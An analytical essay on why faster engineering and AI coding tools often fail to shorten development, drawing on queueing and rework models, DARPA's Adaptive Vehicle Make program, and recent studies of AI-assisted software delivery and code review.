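| Step | Share of time busy | Average time per change (working hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a solution | 50% | 3 |
| Simulating its effect | 92.5% | 25 |
| Project manager's approval | Decides once a week | 20 |
| Ordering the parts | 37.5% | 8 |
| Total | | 56 |

In the model, a change needs only about 5 hours of work but takes 56 working hours, or almost a week and a half. To be 90% sure that a change will be finished, the project manager would have to allow almost two and a half weeks. The ratio of work to elapsed time is realistic. Joseph Blackburn found that in airframe manufacturing, actual work made up as little as 8.5% of the time a change took.

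Amdahl's law implies that a tool that designed solutions instantly would save at most 3 of the 56 hours. If the tool also brought in one extra change a week, the wait for simulation would nearly triple, by Loch and Terwiesch's formula. Two extra changes a week would overload the simulation engineer, unless that engineer saved preparation time by handling more than two similar problems together.

Most of those extra changes come from problems found in testing prototypes, so faster design alone wouldn't produce them. But a tool that let the company build and test prototypes sooner would lead to them. Even if the project had the same problems as before, they would reach the simulation engineer in fewer weeks.

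Ordering parts takes 8 hours per change even though the buyer is busy less than 40% of the time. The project manager approves about 20 changes at one weekly meeting, and the buyer needs two days to work through them. So a fast step that delivers its results in large batches can cause delays even when the next step has plenty of capacity.

### When work creates more work

Rework can delay a project even if nobody ever waits for a reviewer. Suppose each unit of work creates a fraction r of new work, because some of it contains errors or forces changes elsewhere. Correcting the first round creates r² more, correcting that creates r³, and so on. The total is:

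Total work = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The table applies this to a project that would take ten months if nobody made any mistakes.

| Rework fraction r | Total work | Months at the old speed | Months at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25× | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.67× | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.5× | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.33× | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 5× | 50.0 | 25.0 |

If a tool doubles the speed of all the work and r stays at 0.2, the project takes half as long. If r rises to 0.6, the project takes as long as it did without the tool, and above 0.6 it takes longer. In general, when r starts at 0.2, a tool that makes all the work s times faster delays the project only if r rises above 1 − 0.8/s, which is 0.92 for a tenfold speed-up.

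Only a very bad tool would triple the rework fraction, but a smaller increase is enough to cancel the gain from most tools, because few of them double the speed of everything. In the program with 1,000 changes, the tool doubled the speed of writing, but slow review limited the gain for the whole project to a factor of 1.25. If r was 0.2 at first, 800 of those changes were original work and 200 were rework. If more rework raised the total to 1,250, which happens when r is 0.36, the reviewers would need 125 days, as long as the project took before the tool.

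The queue itself can raise r that high. After 20 days with the tool, 120 changes are waiting for review, and a new one waits 12 days. If that change contains a mistaken assumption, engineers write 192 more changes before a reviewer notices, and some of those will rest on the same mistake. Before the tool, they wrote about four changes while waiting for a review. The F-35 program had a similar problem, at much greater expense, when it started production before testing was finished.

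### How late do engineers find their mistakes?

*Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017) traced 58 cases in which engineers missed a requirement in two drone programs at an aerospace company. The programs had 211 system-level requirements in total, and the engineers missed some of them more than once. They found 15 of the misses before they froze the design, 19 in testing and 24 only when the drones were in service.

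Yet in 32 of the 58 cases, the engineers had made the wrong decision before they settled on a concept, most often while working out what each part of the aircraft would be able to do. An error from that early phase took on average about 13 times as many activities to fix if it went unnoticed until system testing or later. That figure counts activities, not hours, and it comes from one company, so it may not apply elsewhere.

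A company can also avoid a delay by leaving a fault unfixed. Tan and colleagues report that for the 24 misses found in service, the company usually revised the requirement and changed how operators used the drone. The program then loses little time, but the customer gets less than it ordered, so the scope has not stayed fixed.

The rework fraction can also rise because people are too busy to prevent errors. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) simulates a company that launches one product a year and always has two in development. Early work on a product, such as finding out what customers want, means engineers make fewer errors when they design it. But when time is short, they skip the early work on the later product to fix the one closest to launch.

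Repenning gave the simulated company 20% more tasks than usual for one year, and it recovered. It never recovered from 25% more, because the engineers skipped much of the early work on the next product, which left them more errors to fix the following year and led them to skip even more early work. The simulation keeps launch dates fixed, so the damage appears as defects, but a company that refused to ship defective products would launch late instead.

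A new tool could cause such a shock if engineers had to learn it during a busy year. Once they know it, though, they have more time, and the simulation suggests that a company with time to spare can absorb larger shocks. This is a good reason to expect better tools to reduce rework, unless managers fill all the extra time with new projects.

### Connected tasks

So far r has been a single number, but in real projects it depends on which tasks affect each other. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, describe these links with a "work transformation matrix". The matrix, A, has a row and a column for each task, and each entry is the amount of rework that one unit of work on the column's task creates for the row's task. If u₀ is the list of tasks at the start, with one unit of work for each, and I is the identity matrix, then:

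Total work on each task = (I − A)⁻¹ u₀

Suppose one engineer designs a car's brake rotor, the disc that the brake pads grip, while another designs the wheel around it. In each round after the first, each engineer has to redo half as much work as the other did in the previous round. They do one unit of work each, then a half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 units each. If they had to redo 80% as much instead of 50%, the total would be 5 units each. A tool that doubled both engineers' speed but also raised this rework rate from 50% to 80% would make their work take 25% longer.

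The project ends only if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. Once the work settles into a steady pattern, each round's work is the previous round's multiplied by this eigenvalue, which is 0.5 and 0.8 in the two examples. Weak links can add up to a large eigenvalue, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of tasks, like Brooks's communication paths. If each of five tasks creates 20% rework for each of the others, the eigenvalue is 0.8 and the total is again 5 units per task. With a sixth such task, the eigenvalue is 1 and the engineers never finish.

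Smith and Eppinger assume that people work on all the tasks in every round and that the rework fractions never change, though they admit that constant fractions are hard to justify from evidence. In practice, engineers who keep undoing each other's work will eventually compromise, or their manager will change the specification or cancel the project.

Smith and Eppinger applied the method to brake design at General Motors, where 28 design parameters depended on each other. They asked engineers how strongly each parameter affected the others and turned the answers into rough fractions of 5%, 25% or 50%. In the model, engineers did about 7.2 times the original work on the car's deceleration rate and 3.4 times on rotor width.

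But the project was held up by heat in the brakes, not by deceleration. General Motors had a good simulation of stopping distance, so engineers could go through many rounds quickly. They had few such tools for predicting how the brakes would heat up and cool down, so they had to rely on slow physical tests. The company then began a large research effort to model the heat better. The fast simulation had kept a great deal of rework from delaying the project, so a high rework fraction doesn't by itself mean that a project will be slow.

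### What can a company do about it?

The remedy for the limit described by Amdahl's law is to speed up whatever step now takes the most time. Amdahl noted that computer designers had overcome one sequential bottleneck after another, although it was always hard to predict how they would do it.

A company can shorten a queue by limiting the work in progress. If it lets no more than 20 changes wait and its reviewers finish 10 a day, a change waits about two days at most. Engineers who reach the limit have to stop writing changes, but they can help review them. *From Project to Process Management* (Adler, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 1995) models companies whose projects compete for the same people and equipment. According to Loch and Terwiesch, the group recommended limiting the number of projects, among other measures. Leading manufacturers that managed development as a process, much as they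 did their factories, cut development time by 30–50%, according to a summary by the University at Buffalo. The approach also included training staff across functions, so we can't credit the limit alone.

Adding review capacity can help even more. If 9.5 changes arrive per day, raising the reviewers' capacity by a fifth, from 10 to 12 per day, cuts the average delay by four fifths, from two days to 0.4. So a company that can give its best new tool to either the designers or the reviewers should often choose the reviewers.

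In Loch and Terwiesch's model, a company can process changes much faster without hiring anyone. If the simulation engineer works up to two hours of overtime in busy weeks and goes home early in quiet ones, simulation takes 14 hours per change instead of 25. The real simulation group spent about a third of its time correcting computer models that the designers could have prepared properly. Having the designers do that preparation cuts the modeled time for design and simulation combined from 28 hours to 12. Giving one manager the authority to check costs, approve changes on the spot and order the parts cuts the time for those steps from 28 hours to 10.

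Finding errors earlier reduces rework, because engineers have built less on top of each mistake. If that lowers r from 0.6 to 0.4, the total work falls by a third. But some errors are hard to find early. In the drone programs, 13 of the missed requirements showed up only in the final flight tests. To catch them earlier, the company would have had to build a flyable version sooner or better predict how the drones would behave.

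Cutting links between parts can save the most work. When the rotor and wheel designers each send back 80%, they do 10 units of work between them. If the wheel still has to follow the rotor but no longer affects it, they do only 2.8 units. Smith and Eppinger suggest specifying the interfaces between parts properly, so that engineers need to negotiate less. But someone then has to choose the rotor's width before anyone knows how hot it will get. The brakes may overheat if the rotor is too narrow, and every car will carry extra weight if it is too wide.

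## Where have better tools shortened development?

In 2010 the research agency DARPA set out to develop military vehicles the way companies develop chips, from standard parts that connect in well-defined ways. Its managers wanted to copy chipmakers and carmakers, who they believed had learned to handle growing complexity without lengthening their projects.

### DARPA's chart

*Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)* (Eremenko and Wiedenman, 2011) plots the months spent on design, integration and testing against product complexity for aerospace vehicles, cars and chips since the 1960s. Development times rise with complexity for aerospace vehicles but stay roughly flat for chips from the Intel 8088 to the Xeon. Eremenko and Wiedenman attribute the flat trend to a new way of designing chips, and they mark a similar change for cars.

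They also report that costs grew by 8–12% a year for aerospace systems, 4% for cars and about zero for chips. These figures include inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 4% a year between 1960 and 2010, so cars hardly became more expensive in real terms. Over fifty years, growth of 8% a year multiplies a cost by 47, and 12% multiplies it by almost 290.

Complexity here means the number of parts plus the number of lines of code, so a bolt counts as much as a line of code. DARPA estimated that an infantry fighting vehicle has at least 30,000 parts. If it also has 10 million lines of code, the parts make up 0.3% of its complexity, and doubling them would barely change its position on the chart. The measure also ignores how parts affect each other, which determines much of the rework. If transistors count as parts, the measure overstates a chip's complexity, because it counts every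 copy of a repeated block.

DARPA was using the chart to justify a program, and the chart includes the fivefold improvement DARPA hoped for. Three of the points are forecasts for next-generation products. The chart also marks the Pentagon's 1969 standard for systems engineering, which DARPA wanted to replace, but there are too few points to show that the standard slowed anyone down.

DARPA's rising aerospace line is a reasonable picture of the most complex aircraft, but it is misleading about the average weapon. Tate found that the typical defense program has taken about eight years since the late 1980s, whereas Defense One's *DARPA seeks to accelerate development processes* (2010) reported DARPA's view that development time had grown exponentially. DARPA plotted time against complexity rather than calendar year, however, and Tate agrees that more complex systems take longer. Both patterns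 can hold if the tools kept pace with the typical system, as Tate suggests, but not with the most ambitious ones. DARPA's line also begins in the 1960s, two decades before Tate's data.

### What chip designers gained

Paul Eremenko, who ran the program, said the chip industry had automated design, moved to higher levels of abstraction, verified designs using models, and separated design from manufacturing (Route Fifty, *DARPA wants to blow up military design process, start over*, 2010).

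Separating chip design from manufacturing depends on design rules, a list of limits that a factory gives its customers, such as the narrowest wire it can print and the smallest gap it can leave between two wires. Software checks every shape in the layout against the list. A chip whose layout passes may still do the wrong calculation, but its wires are unlikely to merge or break in the factory. Designers therefore don't need to understand the factory's machines, and its engineers don't need to understand the design.

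Standard interfaces do something similar for the people designing different blocks. In most digital circuits, each block must have its result ready before the next clock tick. An engineer working on the next block needs to know the deadline and the format of the result, but not how the first block produces it. The main idea of modular design is that engineers can freely change the inside of a module as long as it still behaves as the other modules require. Modularity also makes finished blocks much easier to reuse, as chip companies do for most of their logic.

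These methods let companies design far more complicated chips in roughly the same time as before. They remove some kinds of error much better than others. Very few chips in the 2026 industry survey went into production from their first version.

A vehicle is harder to make modular than a chip. A logic gate uses so little power that it barely disturbs the gates around it, but a large engine heats and shakes everything nearby. Eremenko and Wiedenman distinguish the interactions that engineers want, such as data, power and forces, from those they don't, such as heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. In Digital Engineering's *DARPA’s FANG Challenge Showcases New Set of Design Tools*, Wiedenman explained that teams usually divide a vehicle by engineering discipline and build the parts before discovering unexpected interactions between them, so they have to redesign, rebuild and retest.

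Engineers can leave extra space, cooling and power around each module so that a change in one doesn't affect the others. That adds weight, and a fighter can carry little extra weight. Eremenko and Wiedenman complained that military designers optimize for size, weight and power, which discourages them from using abstraction. An aircraft made of separate modules might be finished sooner but have a shorter range.

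### Cars

Carmakers have clearly shortened development, though they also deal with heat and vibration. Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto compared 29 car projects from the 1980s. After adjusting for differences between the cars, they found that Japanese companies took about 46 months to bring a new model from concept to sale, and American companies about 60. The Japanese companies also used little more than half as many engineering hours.

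Better software can't explain most of that gap, because American companies could buy computer-aided design systems too. Clark and Fujimoto gave more weight to organization. The fastest companies put a powerful manager in charge of the whole car, let suppliers design many of the parts, and started making the dies that stamp the body panels before the panel designs were final.

This last practice resembles the overlap that caused so much rework on the F-35. It worked better for cars partly because toolmakers and designers talked constantly and had made many similar panels before. They could guess which dimensions might still change and leave extra metal there. Nobody on the F-35 program had comparable experience with a stealth fighter that could land vertically.

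Frequent new models also let a company carry over parts and hold unfinished features for the next car, and engineers still remember what went wrong on the last one. Stefan Thomke and Fujimoto later described how Toyota combined records of problems on past cars with computer simulation, so that engineers found more faults before building prototypes. Here better tools saved calendar time, because simulation replaced some of the slow cycles of building and testing.

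Chinese carmakers have cut development time further, to as little as 18 months for a new or redesigned model, Reuters reported in July 2025. That is about 60% less than the Japanese average of the 1980s, although this compares the fastest companies now with typical ones then. The speed doesn't depend entirely on being a Chinese company. Renault developed its electric Twingo, unveiled in November 2025 for sale in 2026, in under two years with the help of an engineering center in Shanghai.

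Some of the improvement comes from how development time is measured. If a company has already developed the battery, motors and underbody for another car, the official figure may leave out much of the hard work. Chinese engineers also often work very long hours, and a carmaker that can update software after the sale can launch a car with some of it unfinished. But cars have gained a great deal of electronics and software since the 1980s, so a drop in what customers ask for is unlikely to explain the shorter development times.

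### An armored vehicle designed like a chip

DARPA called its own attempt Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM). Its META program was to provide software for designing and verifying vehicles, and its iFAB program was to provide a factory that could switch quickly between products. DARPA then planned to prove both by producing an amphibious infantry fighting vehicle. According to DARPA's *AVM*, the goal was to design and build a complete vehicle within one year and to make the development process five times faster than the conventional one. Warwick and Norris reported in Aviation Week in 2010 that some people in the industry were skeptical.

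Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues (2015) write in *The META Toolchain* that the fivefold goal came from comparing defense programs with the chip and car industries. Their team at Vanderbilt University built much of the software. They think development takes so long mainly because engineers cannot predict how a vehicle will behave once it is manufactured, so they need several rounds of building and testing.

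META was supposed to replace most of those rounds with models. For example, a designer would take an engine from a library that described its shape, connections, heat and vibration as well as its power. Software would then combine it with different transmissions and drive shafts and test each combination against the requirements. Simulating every combination in detail would take too much computing, so the software ran simple checks first, then rough simulations of the combinations that passed, and finally detailed physics simulations of a few candidates.

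An early trial with a simple vehicle went quickly. The car company Local Motors asked its online community to design a combat support vehicle, received 159 designs in four weeks and built one in another fourteen weeks. In 2013 DARPA ran a competition to design the fighting vehicle's drivetrain with the META tools. In three months, more than 1,000 people in over 200 teams submitted 51,424 candidate models for automatic evaluation. DARPA then built a test rig of the drivetrain and chassis.

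That throughput of designs is impressive, but *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a forum post about the project, infers that AVM ended without producing a vehicle. DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview* mentions only the test rig for the fighting vehicle, and says DARPA began handing the work to a manufacturing institute in early 2014.

The same overview rates how ready each tool was. The main design editor, the software that searched through combinations of parts, and the tools for simulating blasts and bullets were ready for others to use. Several other verification tools had not been through DARPA's second design trial and needed more development. These included a program for proving that control software and machinery would work safely together, one for predicting wear, and one for analyzing heat and airflow. META had made more progress in generating designs than in eliminating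 the need for physical tests.

The parts library was also small. Eremenko and Wiedenman had estimated that a full one would describe 72,500 parts, but DARPA ended up with just over 1,000 components. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one component can contain many parts, but Sztipanovits and colleagues also judged the library too limited to have a wider impact. Someone has to measure and validate each component model, and a company may not want to publish its engine's weaknesses. Chip designers, by contrast, could rely on libraries that suppliers had a commercial reason to maintain.

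### Was a fivefold speedup realistic?

The most detailed support for the goal came from de Weck's simulation of a project with 3,000 requirements, presented in the MIT lecture slides *Future of Systems Engineering* (2015).

| Simulated project | Months | Development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with no changes | 42.25 | $27.9 million |
| Conventional, with realistic changes | 70 | $51.9 million |
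| With META | 15.75 | $31.5 million |

META makes the realistic project 4.4 times as fast. Avoiding every change would save 27.75 of the project's 70 months, making it only 1.7 times as fast. The other 26.5 months saved, about half of the total, must come from doing the original work faster, mostly by reusing models and exploring designs before all the detailed requirements exist. The cost falls much less than the time, and de Weck's estimate leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the library.

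The simulation's results depend on optimistic assumptions that the library covers half of what the project needs and that engineers catch 70% of problems early. DARPA mainly needed to find out whether META would let engineers catch that many. Schedule pressure, which is a management choice, had the largest effect on whether the simulated project reached the fivefold goal.

De Weck also simulated the electric power system of the Boeing 777, which took five years to develop in the 1990s. The model closely reproduced that time and predicted that development would have taken 16 months with META. The close match is some evidence that the model describes ordinary development well, but not that META would have worked as assumed.

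Sztipanovits and colleagues acknowledged that they needed significantly more data to demonstrate and measure the effect. They also listed unsolved problems. Simulations became too slow when the software always used the most detailed models, and the factory's software described products at a different level of detail from the designers' software. The tools did not yet cover security, and hardly covered reliability. None of this means the approach was wrong, since AVM lasted only a few years, while the chip industry spent decades developing its tools and libraries. A Vanderbilt spinoff later adapted the META software for designing electronics, where modular methods already worked.

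### What the Pentagon can get quickly

Companies and armed services can also save time by choosing projects that need less new development. Tate lists seven kinds of military system that can be ready quickly.

| What the buyer orders | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A product that already exists | MRAP mine-resistant trucks | Rarely a leap ahead |
| An upgrade with mature technology | UH-60M helicopter | Has to fit the old platform's space, power and cooling |
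| A new combination of mature systems | HIMARS, a rocket launcher on an army truck | Rarely a leap ahead |
| A system that users and developers work out together in steps | CREW, jammers against radio-controlled bombs | A leap ahead would take luck |
| A system with very limited requirements | F-117A stealth aircraft | The advantage may not last |
| A system based on technology already demonstrated | Predator drone | The first version may be fragile |
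| A new module for a platform with room to spare | Modernized DDG-51 destroyers | Someone must have built the roomy platform earlier |

Better design tools are not on the list, although they could help with every item. Tate cites an Army review that estimated the time from the decision to seek a new system to approval for production. The estimate was 6 to 11 years for systems with some new components, even if all the technology was mature, and 8 to 14 years for revolutionary systems, even if the Army did everything right.

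The F-117A beat those figures because the Air Force asked for little more than an aircraft that was hard to see on radar. Lockheed took its engines from the F/A-18 and adapted flight-control computers from the F-16. Jeff Wilcox, a Lockheed vice president, told Warwick and Norris that this kind of reuse had let the company develop the aircraft in 18 months. He may have been thinking of Have Blue, the smaller demonstrator that came before it, because the F-117A took 31 months from contract to first flight. The Air Force waited five years for a stealth aircraft counting from the F-117A contract, or seven and a half counting from April 1976, when Lockheed won the contract to build Have Blue.

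Predator had a similar head start. General Atomics received the contract in January 1994 and flew the drone that summer, and it was flying over Bosnia in 1995. But the company had developed it from an earlier drone, which drew on a DARPA project of the 1980s. Tate describes the first Predator as only partly successful and says it needed more robust successors. In both cases the buyer got something useful quickly because other people had already spent years on the hardest part. Tate therefore recommends that the Pentagon keep paying for technology before any particular weapon needs it.

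Modular platforms require the same patience. A ship with spare power and cooling can be fitted with a new radar quickly, but its first crew may get a ship that is little better than the old one. The navy also has to avoid using up the spare capacity before the radar is ready.

### The risk of simply setting a shorter schedule

When managers shorten a space probe's schedule without making the project easier, the probe can fail. Gene Bearden scored the complexity of space probes using technical details such as their destination, propulsion, data links and instruments. Nearly all the probes that failed were ones NASA had tried to develop faster than their scores implied.

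NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, during a period when the agency was trying to build probes faster and more cheaply. One team's software gave thruster force in pounds, while another team's read the figures as newtons. Each program could work correctly alone, so this was a failure of integration. Investigators also criticized thin staffing and inadequate checking, which are common results of a tight budget and schedule.

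Bearden's finding doesn't mean that nearly all rushed probes failed. To judge whether rushing made failure more likely, we also need to know how many of the successful probes were rushed. Suppose NASA launched 40 probes and 10 failed, 9 of them rushed. If it rushed 12 probes in total, three quarters of the rushed ones failed, compared with one in 28 of the others. If it rushed 36, a quarter of each group failed and rushing made no difference. The close link between the probes' complexity and their development time suggests that most got roughly the time they needed. If so, few were rushed, and rushing was dangerous.

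A tool that finds faults earlier could reduce the time needed to develop a probe of a given complexity. But NASA can't use scores based on past missions to predict how much time a new tool will save, and if managers cut the schedule by the amount they hope to save, they may leave less time for testing.

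## Does AI-written code reach users sooner?

Researchers can test how AI affects software development by letting developers use it on some tasks and forbidding it on others. This is a fairer test than was possible for the T-7A, because nobody could build a second one without digital design for comparison. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a well-known trial of this kind in early 2025.

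### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, averaging about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

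Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not have led them to choose more ambitious ones. The result is therefore close to a slowdown in the strict sense, at least for single tasks.

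Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their own code very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. The AI's output was often unreliable, so developers had to check and correct it. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The evidence was mixed or absent for ten other reasons and pointed against the remaining six.

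Several of the five reasons would matter less to a newcomer on a small project. The trial also counted only the developers' own working time, including any corrections after review, so it doesn't show when the code reached users. If a finished change waited three days for a reviewer, those days did not count.

### Why the follow-up probably understates the benefit

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because AI models have improved so much since. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, with data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

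| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. But METR believes the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates.

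Some developers would not join the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand. With AI, five of them take 2 hours each and the other five take 19, so AI cuts the total from 200 hours to 105, a saving of almost half. If the developer submits only the five that take 19 hours to the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

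METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

A reanalysis of the same data gives METR's explanation some support. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time, which are the kind they had most reason to hold back from the experiment.

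METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), let all participants use AI. It randomly assigned them a newer Claude model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it didn't measure the gain over working without AI, which is presumably larger.

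AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. One likely reason is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own.

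### From writing code to merging it

Developers usually write a change on a "feature branch", a separate line of development that doesn't affect anyone else's work. They then open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the change and merge it into the main branch, from which the company releases its software. Automated tests run at both stages.

CircleCI sells a service that runs those tests. In *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, Powell and Schmitt (2026) used 28.7 million automated runs from September 2025 to measure how activity had changed over a year.

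| Teams on CircleCI | Runs on feature branches | Runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median team | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | almost +50% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +85% | +26% |

The typical team apparently wrote more code but merged less often. About 29% of runs on the main branch failed, the worst result in more than five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failure, 13% longer than the year before. CircleCI concludes that review, testing and integration can't keep up with AI. It sells products meant to solve that problem, so it gains if customers agree.

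The figures measure test runs, not deliveries to users. A team that merges two changes together may test them in a single run, so fewer runs don't necessarily mean less new software. The blog post *More code, less delivery* accepts that integration may be a bottleneck but doubts the figures for the top 5%, whose runs lasted an average of six seconds, too short for most useful tests. The evidence that one team in twenty has solved the problem is therefore weak.

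### Throughput first, stability later

In the 2024 survey by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with estimated drops of 1.5% in throughput and 7.2% in stability. Stability is lower when releases fail or need urgent repairs more often. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect which teams adopted AI.

The throughput result reversed the next year. Harvey, in *DORA 2025*, summarizes the later finding as better throughput, but often with reduced stability for teams with weak foundations. According to TechTarget, Harvey was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

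DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes much the same split. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, teams that adopt AI tend to deliver changes faster but with much more instability. In DORA's model, the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6%. At those rates, a team that went from 100 releases a month to 200 would have 12 failures to repair each month instead of 5.

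According to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *DOP 365* (2026), the report also describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months. So a company that measures the effect of AI soon after buying it may see a slowdown that doesn't last.

### How much more software comes out?

The best evidence on whole companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). Chen and Stratton used records of code, tasks and meetings from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, so they could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. The comparison is valid if the two groups would have developed similarly without AI.

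After firms adopted AI agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks, which developers usually close once the code is in use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Bigger tasks could have hidden a real gain, as they did for the Pentagon. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown. They also found no clear drop in the number of engineers, though they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Bigger tasks and smaller teams therefore don't seem to explain much of the missing output, so slower review and extra revisions are the likely cause.

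*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found a larger gain in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% in total, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases with agents that edit code alongside the developer.

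Lines of code are a poor measure of output because AI can write ten lines where a person would write two, but the gain also shrinks between pull requests and releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so a lot of extra AI work is a poor replacement for a little missing human work.

Higher throughput doesn't guarantee a shorter wait here either. If developers work on one release at a time, 30% more releases means each takes about 23% less time. If they work on several at once, users may wait as long as before. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, which may reflect how many apps people want more than how quickly developers can make them.

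### Is the extra code worse?

Reviews may take longer because AI writes worse code, or just because it writes more. The evidence on quality depends heavily on which AI agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents on popular open-source projects and measured how often developers later undid a merged change. Against the same baseline, the odds of a change being undone were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. Overall, the paper found no surge in rework within 90 days of merging.

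Ninety days is too short to show whether code will be hard to maintain in two years. People may also give agents the simpler, better-defined tasks, which would make agents' code look better than it is.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reported that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster, on average, than those from people, possibly because they were smaller and more focused. This is consistent with Chen and Stratton, because a company can get so many quick changes that everyone's work waits longer, as in the earlier model of a review queue.

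Human reviewers also look for things that tests miss. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review almost 300 AI-written changes, most of which had passed an automated test. The maintainers did not know who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the test, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with changes written by people. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others did not fix the problem or broke other code.

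The AI models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. Current models would probably do better. But a company that replaced its reviewers with tests like these would have let many of the faulty changes through.

### Is the delay shrinking?

The delay from failed tests is shrinking, but there is little evidence yet that typical teams wait less for people to review code. Much of the research uses data from before mid-2026, and developers have given coding agents much more work since then. Agents opened more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

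CircleCI's later reports show the improvement in testing. *5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that the success rate on the main branch rose from 70.8% to 76.7% by March 2026. The median stayed at about 1.7 runs a day, but if the success rate applies to the typical team, its successful runs rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 a day, a gain of 8%.

By August the success rate had improved further, and developers were repairing failures sooner. But *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, reports that the median was still about 1.7 runs a day. Since the first quarter, active workflows (the automated sequences that build and test code) had grown by 40% on feature branches and 17% on main branches. So more code was probably reaching main branches overall, although some of that growth could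 have come from new projects. Unfinished work was probably growing faster.

Little's law, a formula for long-run averages, relates unfinished work to waiting time:

Average time per change = changes in progress / changes finished per week

If AI lets a team go from 20 changes in progress to 40, but the team still finishes 10 a week, then by Little's law the average time per change rises from two weeks to four. Slow review is a likely reason the team can't finish more.

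Using AI to review code has not clearly solved this. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Perhaps the developers with the most to review were the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of the benefit.

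Reviewing is changing too. In the survey, 71% said they now focus more on design and on what the code is meant to do, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. Developers also discuss designs with reviewers less before writing the code, so reviewers find some design mistakes later. In the drone programs, late discovery made mistakes far more expensive to fix. Late mistakes are probably easier to fix here, since an agent can rewrite the code in minutes, but the reviewer still has to read it again.

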